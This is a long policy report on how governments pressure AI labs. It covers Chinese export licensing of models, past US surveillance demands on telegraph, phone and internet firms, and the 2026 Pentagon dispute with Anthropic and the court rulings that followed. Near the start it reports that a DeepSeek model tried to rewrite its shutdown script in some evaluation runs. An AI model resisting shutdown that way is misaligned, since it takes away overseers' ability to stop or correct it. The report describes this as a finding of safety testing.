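No available account reports a government order behind this, though the summer talks and officials' habit of giving guidance privately could suggest one. Coverage describes the document as an internal framework, and its tests differ from the ministry's. DeepSeek looks at what a model can do in each area of danger, whereas the draft catalogue uses computation, size and overall rank. DeepSeek's policy is also stricter in one respect, because it could stop a publication for which the ministry would grant an automatic licence.

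DeepSeek had its own reasons to act. It had commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to evaluate one of its models, and the results came out on 25 November. In one test, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of runs without DeepSeek's filters and 12% with them. The policy's red lines come from a framework by Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. This shows where DeepSeek got its ideas about risk, but it is not evidence that the government instructed it to act.

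Guancha adds that Alibaba and Tencent had recently announced measures to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models. The three Chinese companies may have been following a common instruction, or they may have acted because their models had become more dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic, which Beijing does not govern, were slowing parts of their own work on safety grounds in the same weeks, which supports the second explanation.

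### Routine revision or a power in reserve

The ministry calls the October draft a routine revision that targets no country or company. It has adjusted the catalogue several times since 2001, and the draft also includes solar and biomedical entries. Cui Fan, who had advised ByteDance through Xinhua in 2020, defended the draft in Global Times as normal management of technology exports. Although the procedure may be routine, the decision to apply it to the country's best AI models was not. The ministry had spent months discussing the AI industry with its largest companies, and it made registration compulsory before reading any public comments.

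In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is using the draft to show that it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so. The automatic licences fit her reading. They place almost no burden on a lab today, but they establish that publishing an advanced model is an export that requires the state's permission.

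In August, before the draft, Webster (2026) offered a third reading in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, arguing that China had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. Some observers had taken President Xi's July call for open-source development as a promise to leave open models alone. Webster pointed out that the same speech also called for security and "controllability". He had no doubt that the government could stop a lab from publishing weights, by legal or other means, so officials must not have considered the risks of Kimi K3 or DeepSeek's V4 unacceptable.

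Webster also considered what might change their minds. He doubted that political dissent would, since the state watches online communication closely and the most capable models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. He found a hacking threat to Chinese interests more plausible. But open models bring Chinese companies foreign users, investors and recruits, and they let others supply the chips the labs lack.

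The October draft partly answers Webster's question. For now, the ministry favours openness for published weights and control for private transfers of the same technology. Thorbecke's reading better explains why the ministry would want licences that it intends to grant automatically. Nothing from the ministry or in the known registrations shows that it has refused a lab anything under the draft, so it is still unclear whether it would use the power against an open release.

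Officials could use the export controls without writing to each lab, by removing open-source releases from the list of cases that qualify for automatic licences. Every Chinese company with a restricted model would then have to wait for permission to publish it. The ministries changed the catalogue overnight in 2020, but a similar change now would come too late for Kimi K3.

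## How US phone and internet companies answered secret government demands

Outsiders rarely learn how Chinese companies respond to their legal duties to assist the intelligence agencies, but more is known about American companies. On at least three occasions since 1945, US officials secretly asked several competing companies for much the same data, and Senate investigators, leakers and judges later revealed how the companies answered.

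### Telegrams, 1945 to 1975

During the Second World War, American censors had access to every international telegram. When the war ended, the Army wanted to keep reading foreign traffic, and in August 1945 it sent two representatives to ITT, Western Union and RCA, which carried most of it. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, later obtained the Army's account of the visits. An ITT official flatly refused. A Western Union vice president agreed, unless the Attorney General ruled the practice illegal. The representatives then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company that failed to cooperate. ITT's president agreed the same day, provided that the Attorney General found the scheme lawful, and RCA's president was willing to cooperate on similar terms.

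The companies' lawyers had all advised against supplying the telegrams. The Communications Act of 1934 forbade anyone who handled a message to disclose its contents, and the executives also feared that their employees' union would expose them. They were prepared to overrule their lawyers if the Attorney General would protect them. The committee found no evidence that he promised to, but by 9 October all three companies were supplying telegrams to the operation, code-named SHAMROCK.

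In 1947 the companies asked for firmer promises. Defense Secretary James Forrestal, speaking for President Truman, told ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but he warned that he could not bind his successors. In 1948 his department tried to get Congress to change the law, then let the bill drop to avoid an open debate in the Senate. The next defense secretary renewed the assurances in 1949. The committee found no later ones, so the companies cooperated for another quarter of a century based on promises from officials who had left office.

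Hardly anyone was in a position to object, because at first only two or three people in each company knew of the arrangement, and the managers who inherited it assumed that someone had checked it. The companies received no payment. According to Church's public statement for the Church Committee, they understood that the government would take only the messages of foreign intelligence targets. None of their officials could recall asking what else it did with the messages. By the time RCA and ITT began storing messages on magnetic tape in the 1960s, the National Security Agency (NSA) was in charge of SHAMROCK, and it could search the tapes by name. It searched for Americans on a watch list that came to include antiwar and civil rights activists. Near the end of the program, NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month.

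Western Union's international business, which had supplied much less than the others, dropped out in 1972 after its executives discovered that the copying was still going on. The committee's account mentions no penalty, so a company could apparently have left at any time if someone senior enough had known about the copying.

The committee's investigator, L. Britt Snider, got his first lead in May 1975 from a CIA file on past misconduct, which mentioned a New York office where the NSA copied telegrams. The defense secretary ended SHAMROCK that month. President Ford telephoned senators to ask them not to publish, and his Attorney General pleaded with them in person. The senators voted to publish anyway, and Church read out the report, including the companies' names, on 6 November. In *Recollections of the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*, Snider writes that he had argued against naming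 the companies because they had acted out of patriotism and other firms might refuse to help in future. Customers soon sued the companies. Snider later concluded that industry's relations with the agencies had survived, though companies now wanted written agreements and involved their lawyers more.

### Seven companies after September 2001

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect calls, emails and phone records without warrants. A draft history by the NSA Office of the Inspector General describes how the agency approached seven companies but identifies them only by letter. The draft dates from March 2009 and became public in June 2013, according to the ACLU's *Draft NSA IG Report* (2013).

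Companies A, B and C gave the NSA access to about 81% of international calls into and out of the United States. All three agreed within days, and A and B had asked how they could help before the programme existed. The other four companies were less useful to the agency:

- Company D, an internet provider, gave minimal help.
- Company E's chief executive agreed to supply call records to help protect the 2002 Winter Olympics, but its general counsel eventually decided against it.
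- Company F's chief executive also agreed, but the company stayed out because it feared lawsuits.
- Company G wanted to consult an outside lawyer, and the NSA withdrew its request rather than let another person into the secret.

In 1945, companies had gone ahead despite their lawyers' objections, but this time such objections kept Company E out, and fear of liability kept out Company F. The NSA also made refusal easier by telling the companies that participation was voluntary. To reassure those that took part, it sent them 147 letters over five years. At first, the letters said that the president had authorised the request and that the Attorney General considered it lawful. Alberto Gonzales, a former Attorney General, told the Offices of Inspectors General (2009) that it was important for the companies' staff to know of this approval.

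Some companies wanted the government to compel them. In 2003 Company C asked for a written legal opinion and a directive to comply, and received both in a letter. After the New York Times exposed the warrantless wiretapping in December 2005, a provider of phone records asked for a court order. The surveillance court issued one in May 2006 that gave the NSA essentially the same access as before. A company that asks for an order may have no objection to the work and only want protection from customers' lawsuits.

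### What happened to Qwest

Qwest, a phone company based in Denver, refused to hand over its customers' call records to the NSA. In a statement quoted by The Spokesman-Review, the lawyer for its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said Nacchio had asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal authority and learned that it did not. People with direct knowledge of the talks told reporters that the NSA described Qwest as the lone holdout among the big phone companies and hinted that it might lose classified contracts if it refused. Qwest asked the NSA to take the request to the surveillance court. The NSA declined, reportedly because the court might not agree with it. Nacchio's successor ended the talks in late 2004. The refusal left a gap in the NSA's database, but AT&T and Verizon could fill part of it because they also had customers in Qwest's region.

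Nacchio later claimed that the NSA and other agencies punished Qwest by denying it contracts after he turned down a request at a meeting on 27 February 2001, according to ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007). He made this claim while appealing his conviction for insider trading. Prosecutors had shown that he sold shares in April and May 2001 after colleagues warned him that Qwest was relying on one-off sales to meet its forecasts. He had wanted to tell the jury that he expected secret government work to make up the difference, but the trial judge excluded the classified evidence.

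An appeals panel upheld the exclusion of this evidence. In *United States of America v. Joseph P. Nacchio* (2008), Judge McConnell reasoned that someone who trades on secret bad news cannot use secret good news as a defence, so the evidence could not have cleared Nacchio even if it was true. The panel ordered a new trial because it found that the trial judge had wrongly excluded an expert witness, but the full court reversed that decision and affirmed the conviction, as Judge Holmes recounted in a later opinion. Nacchio was serving a sentence of five years and ten months when he dropped his last appeal (Vuong, *Court approves Nacchio's request to drop appeal*).

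The panel never decided whether the government had retaliated. Nacchio's own lawyer had earlier dated the request to autumn 2001, months after the share sales, which also casts doubt on Nacchio's account. There is good evidence that Qwest refused and that officials raised the subject of future contracts, but no proof that Qwest lost business as a result. Other companies could still have concluded from the allegation that refusing might lose them government business.

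### Immunity for the companies that helped

Customers filed dozens of lawsuits against AT&T, Verizon and other phone companies. The Bush administration asked Congress to stop the lawsuits, and Congress did so in the FISA Amendments Act, which Bush signed on 10 July 2008, according to a declassified review by the NSA Office of the Inspector General. The Act required judges to dismiss a suit if the Attorney General certified, with enough evidence, that the company had acted on a written request describing the programme as lawful and authorised by the president. The NSA's letters fit this description. A federal judge dismissed the main cases in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

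The law weakened the best argument a company's lawyers had for refusing. Companies that cooperated had spent years in court but paid no damages. A cautious lawyer could still argue that Congress might not protect them a second time.

### PRISM and Yahoo's challenge

The same act created Section 702, the legal basis for the NSA's PRISM programme. Section 702 let the Attorney General and the director of national intelligence authorise surveillance of foreigners outside the United States for up to a year at a time. The surveillance court approved the general procedures but not the individual targets. Officials then sent directives requiring companies to supply the targets' messages. A company could challenge a directive in the surveillance court, and the government could ask the court to enforce it. Companies that complied were entitled to payment and protected from lawsuits, so they no longer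 needed private promises like Forrestal's.

According to an NSA slide that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, the agency began collecting data from Microsoft in September 2007, from Yahoo in March 2008, from Google, Facebook and PalTalk in 2009, from YouTube in 2010, from Skype and AOL in 2011, and from Apple in October 2012. The earliest collection fell under the Protect America Act, a temporary 2007 law that Section 702 replaced.

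Yahoo refused to obey directives under the temporary law, and in November 2007 the government asked the surveillance court to compel it. A chronology by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI 2014) describes what followed. Yahoo argued that the directives violated its customers' constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. On 25 April 2008 the court ruled against Yahoo, holding that foreign intelligence work of this kind did not require a warrant. On 9 May the government asked the court to hold Yahoo in contempt, and the court refused to suspend its order during an appeal. Yahoo filed a report on its compliance five days later. It lost the appeal in August and did not take the case to the Supreme Court.

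The slide lists March 2008 as the start of collection from Yahoo, but the court's order came later, so the slide's dates may not show when companies first delivered data.

The government had threatened Yahoo with a fine of $250,000 a day, as Lever (2014), in *US threatened Yahoo with huge fine over surveillance*, reported when the court unsealed the papers. It wanted the fine to double every week. Four weeks of defiance would have cost

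7 × $250,000 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) ≈ $26 million,

and the fifth week alone another $28 million. Even a very rich company could not have held out for long. China's fines for refusing to help the security services are tiny by comparison.

Yahoo's defeat also made it harder for other companies to refuse. With the court's permission, officials secretly showed other technology companies documents from the case to persuade them to comply, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine to get Yahoo to turn over*. The appeals court published a version of its opinion in January 2009 without naming Yahoo, and the company got no credit for its challenge until after Snowden's leaks. In 2014 its general counsel, Ron Bell, could finally write that Yahoo had considered the surveillance "unconstitutional and overbroad", as quoted in Feeney (2014), *Yahoo faced steep fines for ignoring government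 data demands*.

### Encryption, published figures and Apple's refusal

The companies became less cooperative once their customers knew they had been answering secret demands. Snowden's documents showed that the NSA was also tapping the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad, without the companies' help. Google and Yahoo encrypted those links, and Microsoft announced similar measures. In 2014 Apple changed the iPhone so that it could no longer unlock a customer's device for the police. Five rival companies that had answered the NSA separately now acted together, suing in the surveillance court for the right to publish how many secret orders they received. In January 2014 the Justice Department agreed to let them publish the numbers in broad ranges.

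Apple made the most open refusal in February 2016, after a federal magistrate judge in California ordered it to help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino. Apple had already handed over the data on its own servers, but the FBI also wanted it to write software that would remove the phone's limits on guessing the passcode. The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their work.

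Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, published a letter rejecting the order the day it was issued, and the company asked the court to withdraw it. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon filed a brief in Apple's support. In late March the government dropped the case because someone else had sold it a way into the phone. No higher court decided whether a judge could make Apple write the software.

Apple had been supplying data under PRISM for more than three years when it received the FBI's order. It objected partly because complying would have meant building something new that weakened its own product. It was also free to talk about the order, and could present its refusal as a defence of its customers.

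### What secrecy and immunity changed

| | Demand | How the companies answered | Time before the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | Copies of telegrams | All three supplied them, ITT after first refusing | 30 years |
| Programme of 2001 | Calls, emails and records | Of seven in the NSA's draft, three helped fully, one a little and two backed out; the NSA dropped one | 4 years |
| PRISM | Foreign targets' messages | All nine listed services supplied them, Yahoo after losing in court | Almost 6 years |
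| Apple, 2016 | New software | Apple refused | Same day |

Refusal worked best when the government lacked a binding order. Qwest and companies E and F could decline, whereas Yahoo had to fight in court and lost. After 2001, three willing companies gave the NSA most of the international calls it wanted, so the refusals reduced what it collected but did not stop the programme.

Secrecy helped officials deal with the companies one at a time. Officials told ITT and Qwest that they were the only companies refusing, and companies A, B and C began collecting without being officially told of one another's agreements. Secrecy also kept customers from rewarding a company that refused or leaving one that agreed. Immunity then removed much of the legal risk of agreeing. An American company could contest a directive in court, an option with no clear equivalent for a Chinese lab, but this was little help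 to Yahoo because the judges sided with the government and the public could not follow the argument.

These precedents apply most directly to people's conversations with chatbots. An AI lab that stores and processes users' messages would probably count as a provider under Section 702, and the government could demand a foreign target's chats much as it demanded emails from Yahoo.

These cases are a weaker guide to whether the government could control the models themselves. Copying telegrams or emails takes a company little work and leaves its product unchanged. An order to train a model for the military, or to remove its safeguards, would be closer to what the FBI asked of Apple. Apple estimated that complying would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. Retraining a frontier model could take far more people and months of computing time.

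## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

The US government could try to order a lab to adapt its models for the military, but buying them is easier. In mid-2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Within months it wanted new terms. Anthropic would not agree to all of them, and in February 2026 the government tried to cut the company off from federal work and from every business that supplied the armed forces.

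### How a small contract creates leverage

The awards were small compared with most of the labs' revenue. Anthropic's ran for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year. In February 2026 the company reported annualised revenue of $14 billion, which puts the award at

$100 million ÷ $14 billion ≈ 0.7%.

OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $400 billion that year. The award mattered more to xAI, which reportedly expected revenue of about $500 million in 2025.

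Anthropic could afford to lose 0.7% of its revenue, but the reaction of other companies was a greater threat. Contractors such as Palantir, a data analysis firm, build Claude into products they sell to the military, and they will drop any component the military refuses to accept. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they took full effect, would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That is at least 20 times a year's income from the award. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic had a motive to estimate high, but the government did not rebut the figures.

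### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its rules for military customers were looser than its public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

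In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that surveillance law predated AI.

The disagreement was therefore about legal uses that Anthropic considered unsafe or wrong. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant, and Amodei warned that AI could combine such records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Pentagon policy calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons.

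In *The Situation*, Wittes (2026) supported Anthropic's lawsuit but thought the company's red lines needed refinement, because it was unclear what "mass surveillance" and "lethal autonomous warfare" meant. An officer in the middle of an operation would need to know whether a particular task crossed a red line.

The Pentagon also argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had offered in December to consider exceptions if officials called them in real time. He took this as a demand for a role in approving operations. Amodei said Anthropic accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

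### The ultimatum and the designation

Two events in January 2026 made an agreement less likely. On 3 January American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and an Anthropic executive later asked a contractor, reportedly Palantir, about Claude's role in the operation. Michael wrote that the inquiry raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. On 9 January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

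Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that could have compelled the company to supply Claude without its restrictions. Anthropic was by then the only one of its peers not supplying a new internal military network, according to Grantham-Philips (2026), in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*.

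Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He had already offered to help the military move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

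Agencies began to comply within hours, before Anthropic had a chance to respond. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with the company, and the Treasury, the personnel office and the housing finance regulator also ended their dealings with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon still ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

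### What OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on the night of 27 February, hours after Hegseth's post. In a statement the next day, it listed three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The first two closely resemble the limits for which the government had punished Anthropic.

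The contract language OpenAI published was weaker than this list. It let the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes" and barred them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. After criticism, including from its own users, OpenAI announced on 2 March that it had added a sentence forbidding intentional use of the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

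As further safeguards, OpenAI kept control over the training and filters that make its models refuse requests, supplied the models only through the cloud, and assigned staff with security clearances to the work. It also said the contract referred to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood in 2026, so that later changes would not loosen its terms. Amodei called these protections "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that The Information obtained. He was criticising a rival at a bad time for his own company, but he had a point about the contract's text, because OpenAI's weapons clause mostly restated existing limits, whereas Anthropic wanted to forbid some uses that the law allowed.

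Several days before Anthropic's deadline, xAI accepted all lawful uses of its models on classified systems, according to press reports. Google followed in April with a classified agreement covering "any lawful government purpose", The Information reported. According to that report, the contract said the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. In February 2025, Google had dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with companies including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had bought xAI.

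### The two laws behind the designation

Hegseth relied on two statutes. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, officials had publicly used either statute only once before, in September 2025.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defense law that Congress drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
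| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| What officials can bar | Use of the supplier in the Pentagon's national security systems, including through subcontractors | An agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
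| Where a company can sue | A federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Upheld (25 September 2026) |

Neither law let Hegseth bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic outside their defense work, and the government later conceded that this part of his announcement had no statutory basis. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explained in April that the surviving designation blocks contractors from using Claude on defense contracts. A contractor could therefore use Claude to design a civilian aircraft but not a military one.

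The 2018 law is also the basis for the order against DeepSeek, but § 4713 let Hegseth act for his own department without a recommendation from the interagency council.

### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under § 3252 on 26 March, and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. Because the government had kept only a short written justification for its actions, her ruling shows unusually clearly how officials decided on them.

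The government's entire case that Anthropic posed a security risk came from a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not. Once the military installs a model, the company has no access to it. The model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon tests any new version before using it. The government did not dispute this and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version.

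Lin found no basis for that fear. Many technology suppliers could deliberately corrupt an update, and Anthropic was unusual only in that it had asked questions and criticised the Pentagon in public. She also pointed to Michael's friendly email of 4 March and to the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential. Officials who believed the company might sabotage their systems would hardly have tried to make it supply them.

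She therefore ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it due process by giving it no chance to respond first. She found that Section 3252 did not apply, because it covers covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its position openly. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. They require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, and there was no evidence that officials had seriously considered milder measures.

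Lin did not order anyone to buy Claude. The Pentagon could choose another supplier, she wrote, as long as it used lawful means.

### The appeals ruling

Anthropic had to challenge the designation under the 2018 law separately. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while the case continued, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need for AI during an active conflict. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). After Lin's ruling, the government told the D.C. Circuit judges that the ruling did not affect their case because the two designations were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk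 designation* (2026).

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the broader wording of the 2018 law. He reasoned that "any person" need not be an adversary and that "manipulate" need not imply bad intentions. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. One refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version.

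Katsas accepted that Anthropic probably acted with noble intentions, but he thought what the company did was enough. The lack of an off switch did not matter to him, because the military would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would shape each of them. He also let Hegseth make what he called "a clean break" rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude. He considered any failure to give advance notice harmless, since Anthropic had answered the Pentagon's reasons in the spring and Hegseth had rejected its answer in June.

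Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes Judge Karen Henderson's dissent. She interpreted "manipulate" from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it covers only deceptive acts meant to subvert a product. She did not think Congress had aimed the law at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

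The majority's reading seems to cover Anthropic's rivals too. Every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI's agreement expressly lets OpenAI control that training. If an honest refusal counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could designate almost any of them. CCIA, a technology trade association, similarly complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk.

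The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for advocating AI regulation. Lin thought the contract dispute alone would not have led to the punishment, since the same restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling Anthropic a risk.

Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's view. Hegseth offered to leave Anthropic alone if it signed, which suggests that its refusal mattered more than its criticism. But a contract dispute doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to forbid private companies from trading with Anthropic. Those measures were before Lin but not the D.C. Circuit, so both judges may have been right about the actions they reviewed.

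On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that the request was supported by Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, along with other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a narrower set of threats.

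The court had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work, while civilian agencies can buy it.

### Why agencies still wanted Mythos

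On 7 April, less than six weeks after Trump's ban, Anthropic announced its Mythos model. The company withheld it from the public because attackers could use its ability to find software flaws. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems. Government agencies had reason to want the same help, since they run a lot of old software. Anthropic briefed senior officials before the release and offered national security customers some of the work for free.

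Amodei met White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together. At about that time, according to press reports that Anthropic gave Lin, the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so although the department had called Anthropic an unacceptable risk, one of its agencies was apparently adopting the company's newest model.

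Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the White House also worked on guidance that would let agencies get around the designation. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Axios in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* that agencies seek such exceptions when they don't want to be bound by another agency's failed negotiation. Hegseth had not softened, telling Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran Anthropic.

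Anthropic's bargaining position improved because, for a few weeks, only Mythos had abilities that the government wanted. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched those abilities. A lab that relies on being indispensable has to keep producing better models than its rivals.

### One refusal and several willing suppliers

Anthropic refused a direct demand from the defense secretary, kept operating, and persuaded one court that the government had broken the law. No Chinese lab is known to have done anything similar. Unlike Yahoo in 2008, Anthropic could also argue its case in public from the start. The briefs supporting it included one from employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity.

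However, Anthropic's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. The government noted that the company's revenue and valuation rose during 2026, but Lin replied that her order had suspended the main measures after a month. Without that order, contractors would have had to decide whether to obey Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. A start-up with less revenue, or one that had to wait a year for a ruling, might have signed.

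The Pentagon got most of what it wanted without compelling anyone. It needed suppliers that accepted lawful use as the standard, and at least three of Anthropic's competitors did so within about two months. Hegseth's remark about other vendors resembles the 1945 warning to ITT that it would be alone in refusing, but this time officials could say it openly. The military still had to replace a model that Hegseth himself had praised.

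It is harder to tell how freely the rivals agreed. xAI accepted before the ultimatum expired, so the punishment of Anthropic can't have persuaded it. OpenAI signed within hours of the designation and asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, which suggests that it wanted both the contract and an end to the dispute. Google agreed in April, after the government had spent weeks showing what could happen to a company that refused. Lin thought Hegseth and Trump had meant to make an example of Anthropic for other AI companies and contractors. But Google might well have signed anyway, since it had dropped its weapons pledge a year earlier.

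## The Defense Production Act and other US emergency powers

Before the Pentagon cut Anthropic off, it threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA). An official said Hegseth would have the Pentagon use Anthropic's models under the act "regardless of if they want to or not", according to *Pete Hegseth tells Anthropic to fall in line with DoD desires*.

Officials never published a draft order, and accounts of what they wanted differ. Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) reported that Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on how the military could use Claude. The law firm Jones Walker described the threat as an attempt to make Anthropic redesign Claude's safety features. The difference matters because the Act gives officials a better case for changing a contract than for changing a model. Rozenshtein thought the contract was the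 more likely target in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026).

Lawfare reported that by 27 February, three days after the threat, the administration had apparently dropped it in favour of the supply-chain risk designation. Officials have not explained why, but a compulsory order would have kept the military dependent on a supplier it distrusted when OpenAI was ready to sign an agreement. As a result, no court has decided whether the Act can override a lab's restrictions.

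### What the Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, and three of its seven original titles remain in force. Section 101(a) of Title I lets the president require companies to put contracts he considers necessary for national defense ahead of all others, and to accept such contracts if he finds the companies capable of performing them. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary.

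Priority orders are routine. A contracting officer rates each one DO or DX. The procurement rule *Priorities and Allocations* requires the supplier to fill DX orders first, then DO orders, then its ordinary work.

Allocation is much rarer. Officials used it to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. The government has barely used it since, according to research by James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, cited by Rozenshtein. Commerce Department regulations allow three kinds of allocation order. Officials can make a company reserve capacity for defense work, limit how much of a material anyone may use for a given purpose, or divert a facility from one use to another. Before controlling a material's distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that meeting defense needs without controls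 would seriously disrupt civilian supply.

Wilful disobedience is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier lab, but the government can also ask a court for an injunction. A judge could then punish further disobedience as contempt, with penalties as large as those Yahoo faced in 2008.

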